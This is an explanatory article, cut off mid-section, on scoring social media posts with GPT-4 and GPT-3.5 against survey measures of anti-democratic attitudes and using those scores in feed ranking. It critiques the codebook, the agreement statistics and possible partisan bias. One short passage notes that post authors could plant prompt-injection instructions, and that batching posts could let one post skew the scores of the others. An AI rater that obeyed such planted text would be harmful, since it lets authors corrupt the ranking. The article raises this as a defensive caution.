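# Societal objective functions: using social-science measures of democratic values as targets for AI systems

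## Why harm to democracy comes with no training labels

A societal objective function is a scoring rule for an AI system. Researchers make one by translating an established social-science measure, usually a set of survey questions, into instructions that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can apply to single items, such as social media posts. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. Their example was a political-science measure of anti-democratic attitudes, whose eight parts range from dislike of the other party to support for partisan violence. They wanted a feed that would leave its readers less hostile to their political opponents.

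An objective function is the quantity that a system's designers set it to raise or lower. Most such systems learn from examples with outcome labels, which are recorded results. A spam filter learns from old emails that people marked as spam, and a feed learns from old posts that people liked or answered. Damage to a democracy leaves no such record on any particular post. The case for borrowing a measure from social science starts with this gap. Jia and colleagues write that "we have lacked observable outcomes" on which to train.

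### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, makes a convenient example because the company has published much of its ranking code. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models predict how the user will react to each one, filters remove posts that are stale or unsafe, and a last step mixes in the advertisements. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced this pipeline through the code and found 13 places where it depends on a model, list or setting that X has not released. The general form of the score is public, though. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write it as

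S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is the weight X gives to that reaction. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0.

Suppose the user is a Democrat and either of two posts could go at the top of the feed. One reports a county's new budget, and the other calls Republicans traitors who should never hold office again. The probabilities below are invented, and only the reply weight is different in the last column.

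| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County budget | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| "Traitors" | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The "traitors" post scores higher with either weight, though by a smaller margin with the newer one. The sum has no term for how the post might change the reader's view of Republicans, because the models that estimate the probabilities learn from logs of what users do. Each time X shows someone a post, it can record whether that person liked it, reposted it or replied, so every view becomes a labelled example with almost no extra effort.

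### The column nobody can fill

Those logs can be thought of as a table with one row for each time a user saw a post, and columns for "liked", "reposted" and "replied". An engineer who wanted the feed to do less political damage would like to add a "harm" column and train a model to predict it. But it isn't clear what to enter in that column for the row where our Democrat scrolled past the "traitors" post on Tuesday morning.

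The harm might be partisan animosity, which means negative thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards the opposing party. This is mostly a state of mind, so logs don't record it. Social scientists call it a construct, a concept that researchers can't observe directly and instead measure through indicators. The usual indicator for partisan animosity is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 meaning no particular feeling. To get this label, X would have to interrupt users and ask them for a rating.

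In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed people about twenty tweets each and asked, after every political one, whether it made them feel better or worse about the other side. This produces a number for each post, but the number reflects a reader's self-reported reaction in the moment, and the researchers doubt that such reactions necessarily last. The harm that worries political scientists comes later, perhaps when a voter refuses to accept a lost election, and a label that arrives months after a post appeared is not much use for ranking it.

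By November the user will also have seen a great many other posts. In the field experiment on X reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, or nearly 5,000 a month. If the user has grown colder towards Republicans, possibly no single post caused the change. The "traitors" post may matter only because it was the fifth of its kind that week.

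Even if a user's attitude grows colder, the feed may not be the cause, since the news, family or the campaign could have had the same effect. The harm done by the feed is the difference between the user's attitude now and the attitude they would have had with a different feed, which nobody ever observes. Likes don't have this problem because the click itself is what the engineer wants to predict.

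Even a complete record of one person's thoughts would not be enough to identify harm to democracy, because democracy is a property of a population. A two-degree drop in one person's feeling thermometer rating doesn't endanger it. The harm depends on how many people distrust their opponents, how much they distrust them, and whether they still cooperate. Feeds also affect people who never see a given post. If hostile posts get attention, authors write more of them, which changes other people's feeds too.

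One way to get labels is to ask people to guess a post's effects. Facebook once surveyed its users about whether posts were good or bad for the world. Their answers are labels, as are the preference labels (judgements that one output is better than another) from which chatbots learn, but the survey answers record opinions that nobody can check against the posts' actual effects.

Some notation makes the gap plain. Let x be a post placed before a particular user, and y(x) the label in the log, say 1 if the user replied and 0 if not. Let π be a ranking policy, meaning the whole rule that decides who sees what and in which order, and let n(x) be 1 if the policy shows x and 0 if it does not. The total number of replies under a policy is then just a sum of labels:

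Replies(π) = Σ n(x) · y(x)

Now let Y(π) be the outcome that matters, for instance average warmth towards the other party after the whole population has used policy π for a year. Y takes a policy as its input. It has no value for a single post. To get back to single posts, one would need a quantity h(x), the effect of each showing, such that for any two policies

Y(π₁) − Y(π₀) = Σ h(x) · [n₁(x) − n₀(x)]

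An experiment can estimate the left-hand side of the equation, but the right-hand side has an unknown for every post and every user, so one experiment gives one equation in millions of unknowns. The equation also simplifies the problem by assuming that effects add up and that history does not matter, though there is some evidence that it does. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X's feed algorithm on or off for nearly 5,000 users. According to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), switching it on was followed by a shift in opinion that persisted after people went back to a chronological feed.

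Platforms face a version of this gap in their own business. A company wants users to be entertained and to return, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that such a high-level goal doesn't help decide which post to show to whom at a given moment. Companies therefore use predicted engagement as a surrogate, a measure that is available early or cheaply and stands in for the outcome of interest. A company can check this surrogate fairly well because it logs every visit and can run a randomised test of any change to the feed on a large number of users, but its logs don't include thermometer readings.

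### How little an experiment supplies

Could a platform run enough surveys to make up for that? The standard formula for comparing two group averages gives an idea of the cost. To detect a difference δ in a measure with standard deviation σ, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the experiment would catch a real difference of that size four times in five. Jia and colleagues found a standard deviation of 22.26 on their thermometer. With σ = 22 and δ = 2 degrees, n comes to about 1,900 per arm, or 3,800 people in all. For that effort the experimenter gets one comparison of two policies. Halve the effect and the number quadruples, to about 7,600 per arm.

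A survey taken beforehand considerably reduces the required sample, because much of the variation in thermometer readings comes from stable differences between people. If the readings before and after correlate at r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². At r = 0.8, that leaves about 680 people per arm. Piccardi and colleagues also took repeated readings inside the feed. From a pilot with 70 people, they calculated that 500 participants in one experiment and 600 in another would let them detect shifts of 2 to 2.5 degrees with 95% power.

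The final sample was 1,256 people. At 158 posts a day each, they must have produced about 1.4 million views in the treatment week, and each view could have given X a label for likes, reposts and replies. The same week produced two thermometer comparisons between a changed feed and an unchanged one, and neither was very precise. For the feed that showed less hostile content, the estimated gain in warmth in the survey afterwards was 2.11 degrees, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06.

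Labeling single posts this way is not feasible. That feed moved about 85 posts per user per day further down, or roughly 600 over the week. If each had contributed equally to a shift of 2 degrees, the effect of one post would be 600 times smaller than the effect of the policy. Detecting it would take 600 squared, or 360,000, times as many people, which is some 680 million per arm to label one post. The posts surely didn't contribute equally, and a few probably matter far more than the rest, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

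So experiments of this size can evaluate one finished policy or a few, but a system that has to score 1,700 candidates whenever someone opens an app needs another signal.

### Why engagement cannot stand in

The easiest substitute for labels of harm to democracy would be the labels platforms already have, such as engagement. If engagement reliably correlated with harm, positively or negatively, an engineer could reuse it as a training label, reversing the sign if necessary.

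The best evidence on what engagement ranking selects comes from a tweet-by-tweet survey that Milli and colleagues ran in February 2023. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet. Compared with the chronological tweets, the engagement-ranked ones expressed more partisan hostility, counting attacks on either side (by 0.24 standard deviations), and more anger (by 0.47, rising to 0.75 among political tweets). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Readers rated the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly higher overall, and rated the political ones among them lower, by 0.18.

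Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that political posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity drew no more than moderate ones. An engineer who treated engagement as a sign of harm and demoted engaging posts would therefore mostly demote political posts, including moderate ones. In the researchers' experiment, feelings towards the other party changed, while likes and reposts showed no statistically significant change. The study may have been too small to detect a modest change in engagement, but a platform monitoring only engagement would have had little sign that users' feelings had changed.

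In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether engagement captures even what the individual user cares about, which ought to be the easier task. They had 715 American X users report their personal values on a standard psychological scale of 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to judge which values each post expressed. For each user, they compared the ranking of stated values with two other rankings, using a correlation that runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed). The values in posts from accounts the user had chosen to follow correlated moderately with the user's own, at 0.302. The values that the "For You" algorithm favoured when it selected from those same posts correlated at −0.150.

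That number is small, and it differs by party, at −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, the Republican figure turned slightly positive while the Democratic one stayed near −0.2. It is probably safer to read the result as misaligned for Democrats and roughly neutral for Republicans.

Replies are the likely cause. In both parties, people's likes and reposts correlated with their stated values. Their replies hardly did, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, which is consistent with users arguing with posts they dislike. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement events, but X's 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which overstates the finding, given the likes and reposts.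 The engagement data are also thin (961 events from 149 people), and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

Li and Gao read the same signal in nearly the opposite way. They treat a reply as a sign of thought, because it takes effort, and a like or repost as a reflex. In their data on the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with tweets linking to low-credibility sources, against 46.4% for high-credibility ones. When they simulated X's algorithm, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of low-credibility tweets and sometimes increased it. Holding a tweet back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did help. So Li and Gao would use replies as a safeguard, while other researchers suspect that replies contribute to the problem. Both groups may well be right about the outcome they studied. The log records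 a considered answer and an insult the same way, as a reply.

X has since changed how it handles replies. In August 2026 its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing ragebait, and that a change the month before had greatly reduced it, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. The figures above therefore describe earlier versions of the feed. The label is still ambiguous, however much weight X gives it.

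Asking users which posts they want at least provides a different signal from engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when people configured a feed around chosen values, the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement order. But survey responses are scarce compared with clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on a workshop with experts from seven major platforms, reports much unrealised potential in such signals and lists the quantity and quality of the data among the barriers to using them.

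The posts readers say they want are also not necessarily good for democracy. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets in their study by what each reader said they wanted, hostility fell, almost entirely because there was less of it towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, and readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished what draws engagement from what a feed should prioritise. They also judged the balance of a feed as a whole, which a yes or no on each post cannot express.

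### The proposal

In September 2023, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues built on Jia and colleagues' method in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, which argued for bringing societal values in general into feed ranking. They grant that platforms already supplement engagement with surveys, content moderation and other corrections, but object that the algorithms still centre on the values of the individual user: personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Social scientists, they argue, have spent decades turning vague societal concepts into measures precise enough for different people to apply consistently, and these measures are now precise enough for a language model to apply too. A platform could then score each post for, say, its support for partisan violence, and weigh that score alongside its predictions of likes and replies. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that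 a gap always remains between a value and its "operational surrogate", such as this score, and that a system optimising the surrogate may exploit the gap.

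## Turning a survey measure into a score for each post

Jia and colleagues wrote a codebook and rated a few hundred posts by hand before they gave a language model any instructions. The codebook turned survey questions written for people into rules that human coders could use to rate Facebook posts.

### The eight variables

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu, 2024) reports an experiment on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. Most participants first saw one of 25 short treatments, such as a video or an article, that might make them less hostile to the other party or more attached to democratic rules. Everyone then answered questions about eight attitudes, each scored from 0 to 100. For each attitude, the table below gives the definition later used in the prompts, a paraphrased survey item as a Democrat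 would see it, and the average score among people who received no treatment.

| Variable | Definition | Sample item for a Democrat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike for opposing partisans | How warm or cold do you feel towards Republicans? | 68.1 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | Should Democrats refuse to accept elections they lose? | 26.5 |
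| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against the other side | Would violence by Democrats be justified if Republicans won more races next time? | 10.8 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic practices to elect one's own side | Would you vote for a Democrat who said the party should reject elections it loses? | 52.5 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working across party lines | How much do you want elected Democrats and Republicans to work together? | 20.9 |
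| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Can you trust most people, or do you need to be very careful? | 53.5 |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side | How comfortable are you having close friends who are Republicans? | 30.7 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Skepticism of facts that favour the other side's worldview | Did Donald Trump lawfully win the 2016 election? | 51.6 |

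Jia and colleagues print a similar table with three of the sample items in the wrong rows. For instance, the question about trusting most people appears next to opposition to bipartisanship. This does not affect the scores, because the prompts include the definitions but not the survey items.

More importantly, the two teams differ in what they call anti-democratic. Voelkel and colleagues use the term only for support for actions that undermine fair elections, checks and balances or civil liberties, or that involve political violence. Three of the eight variables fit this definition: undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and partisan violence. They treat the other five as related attitudes that may harm democracy, and they analyse all eight separately, partly because treatments that reduced one often did little to reduce another. Jia and colleagues call all eight anti-democratic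 attitudes and add them up with equal weights, so a post's unfriendliness towards the other party counts as much towards the total as its support for violence.

They chose this measure because it was broad and had just been used in a very large study. They don't claim that it is the only one that matters or that their version of it is perfect. The same procedure would work with a different construct or a subset of this one.

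### From people to posts

A survey variable describes a person's attitude, and posts have no attitudes, so Jia and colleagues decided to rate each post by how much it would promote the attitude in its audience. Each rating is therefore a prediction about readers, but the coders had no readers to observe and based their predictions on features of the text, such as insults.

The later prompts for the language model are worded differently again. They call for a rating of "the following message's partisan animosity", which sounds like a question about what the post expresses. The different wordings will often lead to the same answer. But a factual report that a gunman attacked a campaign office expresses no hostility and may still frighten readers about the other party. And a post that quotes and condemns a politician's call to ignore an election result contains undemocratic words but argues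 against them.

The team used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for monitoring public posts, to collect 10,000 political Facebook posts from January 2023. These were among the most popular posts on the pages of politicians, parties, government bodies and similar accounts. The team then sampled 405 of them across levels of engagement, from 24 interactions to 92,520.

Two members of the research team then wrote the codebook and did the coding. Some of the rules came from the political-science literature. Others, including a factor they called "emotion or exaggeration", emerged while they were reading posts. On each variable a post gets a 1 if the attitude is absent, a 2 if there is some of it and a 3 if it is strong. With r₁ to r₈ as the eight ratings, the construct score is

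S = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈

so the lowest possible score is 8 and the highest is 24. (The authors call this the "democratic attitude score", but a high value is bad.)

To check that the ratings didn't depend on who made them, the team compared the two coders using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement observed between the coders, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if their ratings were assigned to posts at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. For the total score, alpha was .895, which is high. For single variables, it ranged from .697 for partisan violence to .889 for partisan animosity.

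Those figures come from two colleagues who had developed the rules together. Strangers working only from the written codebook might agree less, and so might a committed Democrat and a committed Republican. Comparing ratings from a Democrat and a Republican would be an especially useful test for a measure of partisanship.

### The rules in the prompts

A societal objective function has to score far more posts than two people can read, so the team wrote a prompt for each variable for GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Each prompt names and defines the variable, lists the factors to look for, and explains how combinations of those factors determine a rating of 1, 2 or 3. The prompts are zero-shot, meaning they include no example posts. GPT-4 then receives the post and returns a rating followed by a reason. Because a language model writes its answer in order, the written reason can't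 have influenced the rating.

The factors and rules are as follows. A post that has none of the factors gets a 1 on every variable.

| Variable | Factors | Rating of 2 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | A: partisan name-calling; B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | A and B |
| Undemocratic practices | A: support for such practices; B1: partisan name-calling; B2: emotion or exaggeration | B1 or B2, without A | A, B1 and B2 |
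| Partisan violence | A: support for such violence; B1: partisan name-calling; B2: emotion or exaggeration | B1 or B2, without A | A, B1 and B2 |
| Undemocratic candidates | A: support for such candidates; B1: partisan name-calling; B2: emotion or exaggeration | A, but not B1 or B2 | A, B1 and B2 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | A: name-calling or terms that reduce trust; B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | A and B |
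| Social distrust | A: name-calling or terms that reduce trust; B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | A and B |
| Social distance | A: terms that increase distrust, hate, prejudice and the like; B1: emotion or exaggeration; B2: events that damage communities, such as a mass shooting | A, but not B1 or B2 | A, B1 and B2 |
| Biased evaluation of facts | A: one-sided facts, or a political stance on a controversial issue; B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | A and B |

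Suppose the hostile post from the earlier feed example reads, "Republicans are traitors, every last one of them, and they should never hold office again." Partisan animosity gets a 3 because "traitors" is partisan name-calling and "every last one of them" is an exaggeration. Opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust also get a 3, since any name-calling combined with any exaggeration is enough under their rules. Partisan violence gets a 2 because name-calling is enough for that score, even though the post contains no violence. Undemocratic practices gets a 2 if one reads the last clause as an angry hope about how people will vote, or a 3 if one reads it as a demand to ban the party from office. Biased evaluation gets a 2 for the exaggeration alone, because the post offers no facts and takes no position on a particular issue.

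The codebook doesn't determine scores for the remaining two variables. The post supports no candidate but contains name-calling and exaggeration, a combination that the rules for undemocratic candidates don't cover. For social distance, the post has hateful terms and exaggeration but mentions no damaging event, which is too many factors for a 2 and too few for a 3. The total is 17 if both variables are scored 1, and 21 if both are scored 3.

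### Gaps and double counting

These gaps are common. Three factors that can each be present or absent give eight combinations. The rules for undemocratic practices and partisan violence each leave out three, which are the cases where a post supports the practice or the violence but doesn't have both name-calling and exaggeration. If "not B1 or B2" means "neither", which is the natural reading, the rules for undemocratic candidates and social distance each leave out five.

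GPT-4 still has to return a number in these cases, so its rating must depend on how it interprets the definition. The human coders presumably used their judgement too.

The missing combinations include some of the posts one would most like a measure of anti-democratic attitudes to catch. Compare the "traitors" post with two more invented ones:

- **Bridge:** "Best day EVER for our county!!! The new bridge is finally open!"
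- **Polling stations:** "Once our party controls the state, it should close half the polling stations in districts that vote for the other side."

| Variable | "Traitors" | Bridge | Polling stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Undemocratic practices | 2 | 2 | no rule |
| Partisan violence | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Undemocratic candidates | no rule | no rule | 1 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 3 | 2 | 1 |
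| Social distrust | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Social distance | no rule | no rule | 1 |
| Biased evaluation of facts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total, with gaps counted as 1 | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| Total, with gaps counted as 3 | 21 | 18 | 11 |

The happy post about the bridge scores worse than the calm proposal to stop opponents from voting, no matter how one fills the gaps. A sensible coder would surely not rate the bridge post this way, but that coder would be overriding the written rules.

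The bridge post scores so badly because "emotion or exaggeration" appears in all eight prompts, and in six of them it alone is enough for a 2. Partisan name-calling also counts towards several variables. Opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust have identical factors, so a rater who looked only at the factors would always give both the same rating, and the total would count it twice. As a result, a large part of the construct score reflects a post's tone.

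The emphasis on tone isn't necessarily bad for a feed, since overheated posts full of insults may well be the ones that make readers colder towards the other party. But it makes "support for partisan violence" a misleading name for what the rater found when it gave a 2. Jia and colleagues point out another drawback, that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice. Under these rules, a furious post about a real abuse of power starts at about 14.

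A revised codebook could fix all of these problems by giving a 2 to any post that calmly supports an undemocratic practice and by considering exaggeration only for partisan animosity. The team expected others to refine the codebook, and says the method doesn't depend on its exact form, but the results below do.

### How closely GPT-4 matched the coders

The team used 205 of the hand-coded posts to improve the prompts and kept the other 200 to test GPT-4's total scores against the human ones. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated) was .754. Alpha was .778, and GPT-4's total was off by 1.235 points on average, more often too low than too high.

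The next table shows the results for each variable. Accuracy is the share of posts to which GPT-4 gave exactly the coders' rating. For each possible rating, F1 combines the share of posts GPT-4 gave that rating where the coders agreed with the share of posts the coders gave that rating where GPT-4 agreed. Judging by the numbers, the team averaged F1 over the possible ratings, so a rare 3 counts as much as a common 1. The last column is for GPT-3.5, an older model that the team tested with the same prompts.

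| Variable | Alpha, coder with coder | Alpha, GPT-4 with coders | Accuracy, GPT-4 | F1, GPT-4 | Alpha, GPT-3.5 with coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | .889 | .806 | .905 | .711 | .694 |
| Undemocratic practices | .798 | −.093 | .725 | .303 | −.003 |
| Partisan violence | .697 | .730 | .900 | .865 | .356 |
| Undemocratic candidates | .798 | .321 | .975 | .496 | .039 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | .810 | .689 | .890 | .561 | .621 |
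| Social distrust | .775 | .608 | .790 | .611 | .628 |
| Social distance | .807 | .685 | .775 | .551 | .637 |
| Biased evaluation of facts | .756 | .507 | .560 | .515 | .737 |
| Total score | .895 | .778 | | | .761 |

GPT-4's mean accuracy of .815 over the eight variables overstates how well it did. The coders gave a 1 in 79.2% of cases, so always answering 1 would have achieved an accuracy of .792. The mean F1 of .577 is a fairer summary of GPT-4's performance on individual variables, and it is mediocre.

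The total score does better on this kind of check. If 79.2% of ratings are 1, a rater that gave every post the minimum score of 8 would be off by between 1.7 and 3.3 points on average, depending on the mix of 2s and 3s among the remaining ratings. GPT-4's average error is lower, at 1.235 points. Ranking a feed depends on the order of posts, and a rank correlation of about .75 is good enough to be useful for that, though clearly lower than the agreement between the two coders.

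### Two variables that went wrong

GPT-4 did worst on support for undemocratic practices and support for undemocratic candidates. Jia and colleagues put this down to rarity. On each of the two variables, the coders had given a 1 to 99% of the test posts, which leaves two posts out of 200 with anything higher. (The survey gives a rather different picture of people, who on average put themselves near the middle of the scale when asked about voting for an undemocratic candidate of their own party. Few of the posts expressed anything of the kind.)

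Rarity certainly lowers alpha. When nearly every rating is a 1, two raters would agree almost all the time by chance, so the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ) is tiny and a few actual disagreements can bring alpha close to zero. This happened with undemocratic candidates, where GPT-4 matched the coders on all but five posts (97.5% agreement) but alpha was only .321.

On undemocratic practices, which were just as rare, GPT-4 disagreed with the coders on 55 posts. It can have missed at most two of those, so it flagged at least 53 posts where the coders had found nothing. Rarity doesn't explain why it did this for practices and not for candidates.

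The scoring rules are the more likely explanation. The prompt for undemocratic practices has a rule that GPT-4 should give a 2 for name-calling or exaggeration alone, but the prompt for undemocratic candidates doesn't. A model would give many 2s on the first variable and few on the second just by following these rules.

The coders can't have been following the printed rule for undemocratic practices. Any post with partisan name-calling or exaggeration gets at least a 2 on partisan animosity, and under the printed rules almost any such post should also get at least a 2 on undemocratic practices. If the coders had followed those rules, they would have rated similar numbers of posts above 1 on the two variables. But they rated only two posts above 1 on undemocratic practices, and they must have rated many more above 1 on partisan animosity, since an alpha of .806 would otherwise be impossible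 with 19 disagreements. They seem to have gone above 1 on undemocratic practices only when a post actually supported one, which is sensible, but the prompt didn't include this rule. If so, that omission would explain part of GPT-4's apparent failure.

The opposite may have happened with partisan violence. The printed rule has the same form, but the coders and GPT-4 agreed well. All three of GPT-4's published figures match exactly if both rated the same 141 posts a 1 and the same 39 a 2, and disagreed on the remaining 20. These counts are a reconstruction, and other combinations might fit. If they are correct, the coders gave between 39 and 59 posts a rating above 1 for support for partisan violence, though under the rule for a 2 none of those posts supported it. GPT-4's F1 for this variable, the best in the table, would then largely reflect agreement about tone.

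GPT-3.5's results also suggest that the model wasn't the main limitation. Its rank correlation with the coders was .759, slightly higher than GPT-4's. Its average error was slightly smaller, at 1.135 points, and its mean F1 works out to .616, against .577 for GPT-4. It did much better than GPT-4 on biased evaluation of facts and much worse on partisan violence. With 200 posts, small differences in the totals mean little. Still, if a stronger model brings no visible gain, the codebook and the human labels probably limit agreement more than the model does. A model that followed the printed rule more strictly might even agree less with the coders on undemocratic practices.

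A post's score can also vary between runs, because the team ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to its answers. They don't report how much the scores varied, which a platform would want to know before using them to order a feed.

### Yes-or-no questions for a live feed

Piccardi and colleagues needed scores within seconds, while a participant waited for X to load, so they used a much simpler procedure. Each of their prompts contains a direct question about a batch of posts, such as whether the messages express partisan animosity, and the definition of the variable. GPT-3.5 Turbo, chosen for its balance of speed and accuracy, answered yes or no for each post. A post's score is its number of yeses, from 0 to 8, and the experiment treated posts scoring at least four as expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA).

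Most of the factor rules are gone from this version. Name-calling and exaggeration no longer appear, although the question about social distance still mentions terms that increase distrust or hate, and the one about biased evaluation still mentions taking a political stance on a controversial issue. The wording also makes clear that the rater is judging what a post expresses, with no reference to its effect on the audience.

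This mostly improves the scores for the three invented posts. The bridge post should get a 0. The "traitors" post expresses animosity and social distance, probably opposition to bipartisanship, and perhaps one or two of the others, so it scores around the cut-off. The polling-station post gets a yes for undemocratic practices and possibly for one or two others. Its score is still well below four, so a calm proposal to keep opponents from voting would still count as harmless.

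The data from X point to the same weakness. When the researchers looked at which answers tended to occur together, the eight variables fell into three groups. Undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and partisan violence formed one group, and opposition to bipartisanship stood alone. The third group had four variables: partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts. A post can therefore reach the cut-off of four through this group without expressing any of the attitudes that Voelkel and colleagues would call antidemocratic, while a post that expresses only those three antidemocratic attitudes falls one short.

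Speed required other compromises. The team used a smaller model, trained on 45,000 posts labelled by GPT-4, to filter out non-political posts before sending the rest to GPT-3.5. In a check against 300 posts labelled by people, this filter found 90.5% of the political posts. The others would have gone without a score. The team put up to ten posts in each prompt, so that ten political posts needed eight requests to OpenAI instead of 80. If an answer took longer than eight seconds, the software recorded the variable as absent, which can only lower scores. GPT-3.5 received only text, including the text of quoted posts and the headlines of linked articles, so it would have missed hostility that appeared only in a picture.

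Batching may also create a security problem. Jia and colleagues warn that people who write posts could attack a language-model rater with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model inside a post. When ten posts share a prompt, an instruction in one could conceivably change the scores of the other nine.

Piccardi and colleagues overstate the accuracy of their yes-or-no classifier when they cite the earlier study to say it is as accurate as trained annotators are with each other. In that study, alpha was .895 between the two coders and .778 between GPT-4 and the coders, and GPT-4's alpha was the higher of the two on only one variable, partisan violence. The study also tested different prompts, with a three-point scale, on Facebook posts. GPT-3.5 did almost as well as GPT-4 on the total score, which is somewhat reassuring, but its alpha was close to zero for undemocratic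 practices and undemocratic candidates and only .356 for partisan violence.

A direct question may well work better than the original rules did, especially for undemocratic practices. We can't tell from the field study because the researchers report no comparison of the yes-or-no labels with human judgements. Having people code a few hundred of the posts from X with the same eight questions would have added little work to an experiment of that size.

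### Errors that could favour one side

Random errors make a score less useful. Errors that depend on a post's politics or its author's writing style are more serious, because a platform using the score would limit one group's speech more than another's for the same content.

In the field study, GPT-3.5 classified 34.25% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as AAPA and 28.54% of those in Democrats' feeds. The two groups saw different posts, which may really have differed by about that much, or by more or less, so the gap isn't evidence of bias in either direction. The survey doesn't provide a baseline either. Voelkel and colleagues found that Republicans expressed more support for undemocratic practices and candidates, while Democrats expressed more support for partisan violence and a stronger wish to keep away from the other side, but these differences between people don't determine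 what appears in their feeds.

A researcher could test for party bias by swapping "Democrats" and "Republicans", along with the names of comparable politicians, in several hundred posts and checking whether the scores change. Some swapped posts would be absurd and would have to be thrown out. Another test is to compare the rater's errors on posts from left-wing and right-wing pages, using coders from both parties as the standard. Jia and colleagues could have done part of this comparison, since they knew which pages their 405 posts came from, but they report agreement only for the test posts as a whole.

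Voelkel and colleagues guarded against partisan bias in their survey by writing items in mirrored pairs, so that one party's supporters answered about the 2016 election and the other's about 2020. The prompts lack this safeguard because posts don't come in such pairs. Judging whether a post presents political facts selectively requires a view of what the full facts are, so a political slant in the model could affect the score. GPT-4 was also least accurate on this variable, biased evaluation of facts, at .560.

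Dialect raises a similar problem. Jia and colleagues caution that a model may miss anti-democratic speech from a community whose writing it understands poorly, though they did not measure this. Scores could also be too high. If a community habitually writes with more emphasis, or uses insults jokingly among friends, a codebook that counts exaggeration in all eight variables will tend to give that community's posts higher scores for the same opinions. To detect either error, researchers would need to have coders who know the dialect rate a sample of posts in it, then check whether the model's scores are consistently higher or lower than theirs.

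## Turning the scores into a ranking rule or a training signal

Jia et al. and Piccardi et al. used handwritten rules to move or hid posts according to their scores, and did not train a ranking model on the scores. A platform could do so, but there is much less published work on that.

### Sorting, replacing and masking

Jia and colleagues used their scores to build three kinds of feed. The downranking feed sorts posts by total score, so those most likely to promote anti-democratic attitudes come last. The other two keep posts in order of engagement and change only the anti-democratic ones. The remove-and-replace feed swaps these for pro-democratic ones from the same collection of 405 posts, and the content-warning feed blurs them until the reader clicks.

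Sorting by score doesn't need a cut-off, but it ignores everything else about a post. A fascinating post with a score of 9 goes below a dull one with an 8, even though GPT-4's totals were off by more than a point on average. Many posts will also tie at the low end, because nearly four in five of the coders' ratings were a 1, and some other rule has to order those posts. Replacement leaves more of the original feed in place, but the reader sees both fewer hostile posts and more friendly ones, and either change could explain any effect.

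### A penalty in the ranking formula

Platforms depend on engagement, so they are unlikely to rank by anti-democratic attitudes alone. A more realistic option, in line with what Bernstein and colleagues proposed, is to subtract a penalty from the engagement score:

S(x) = E(x) − λ · c(x)

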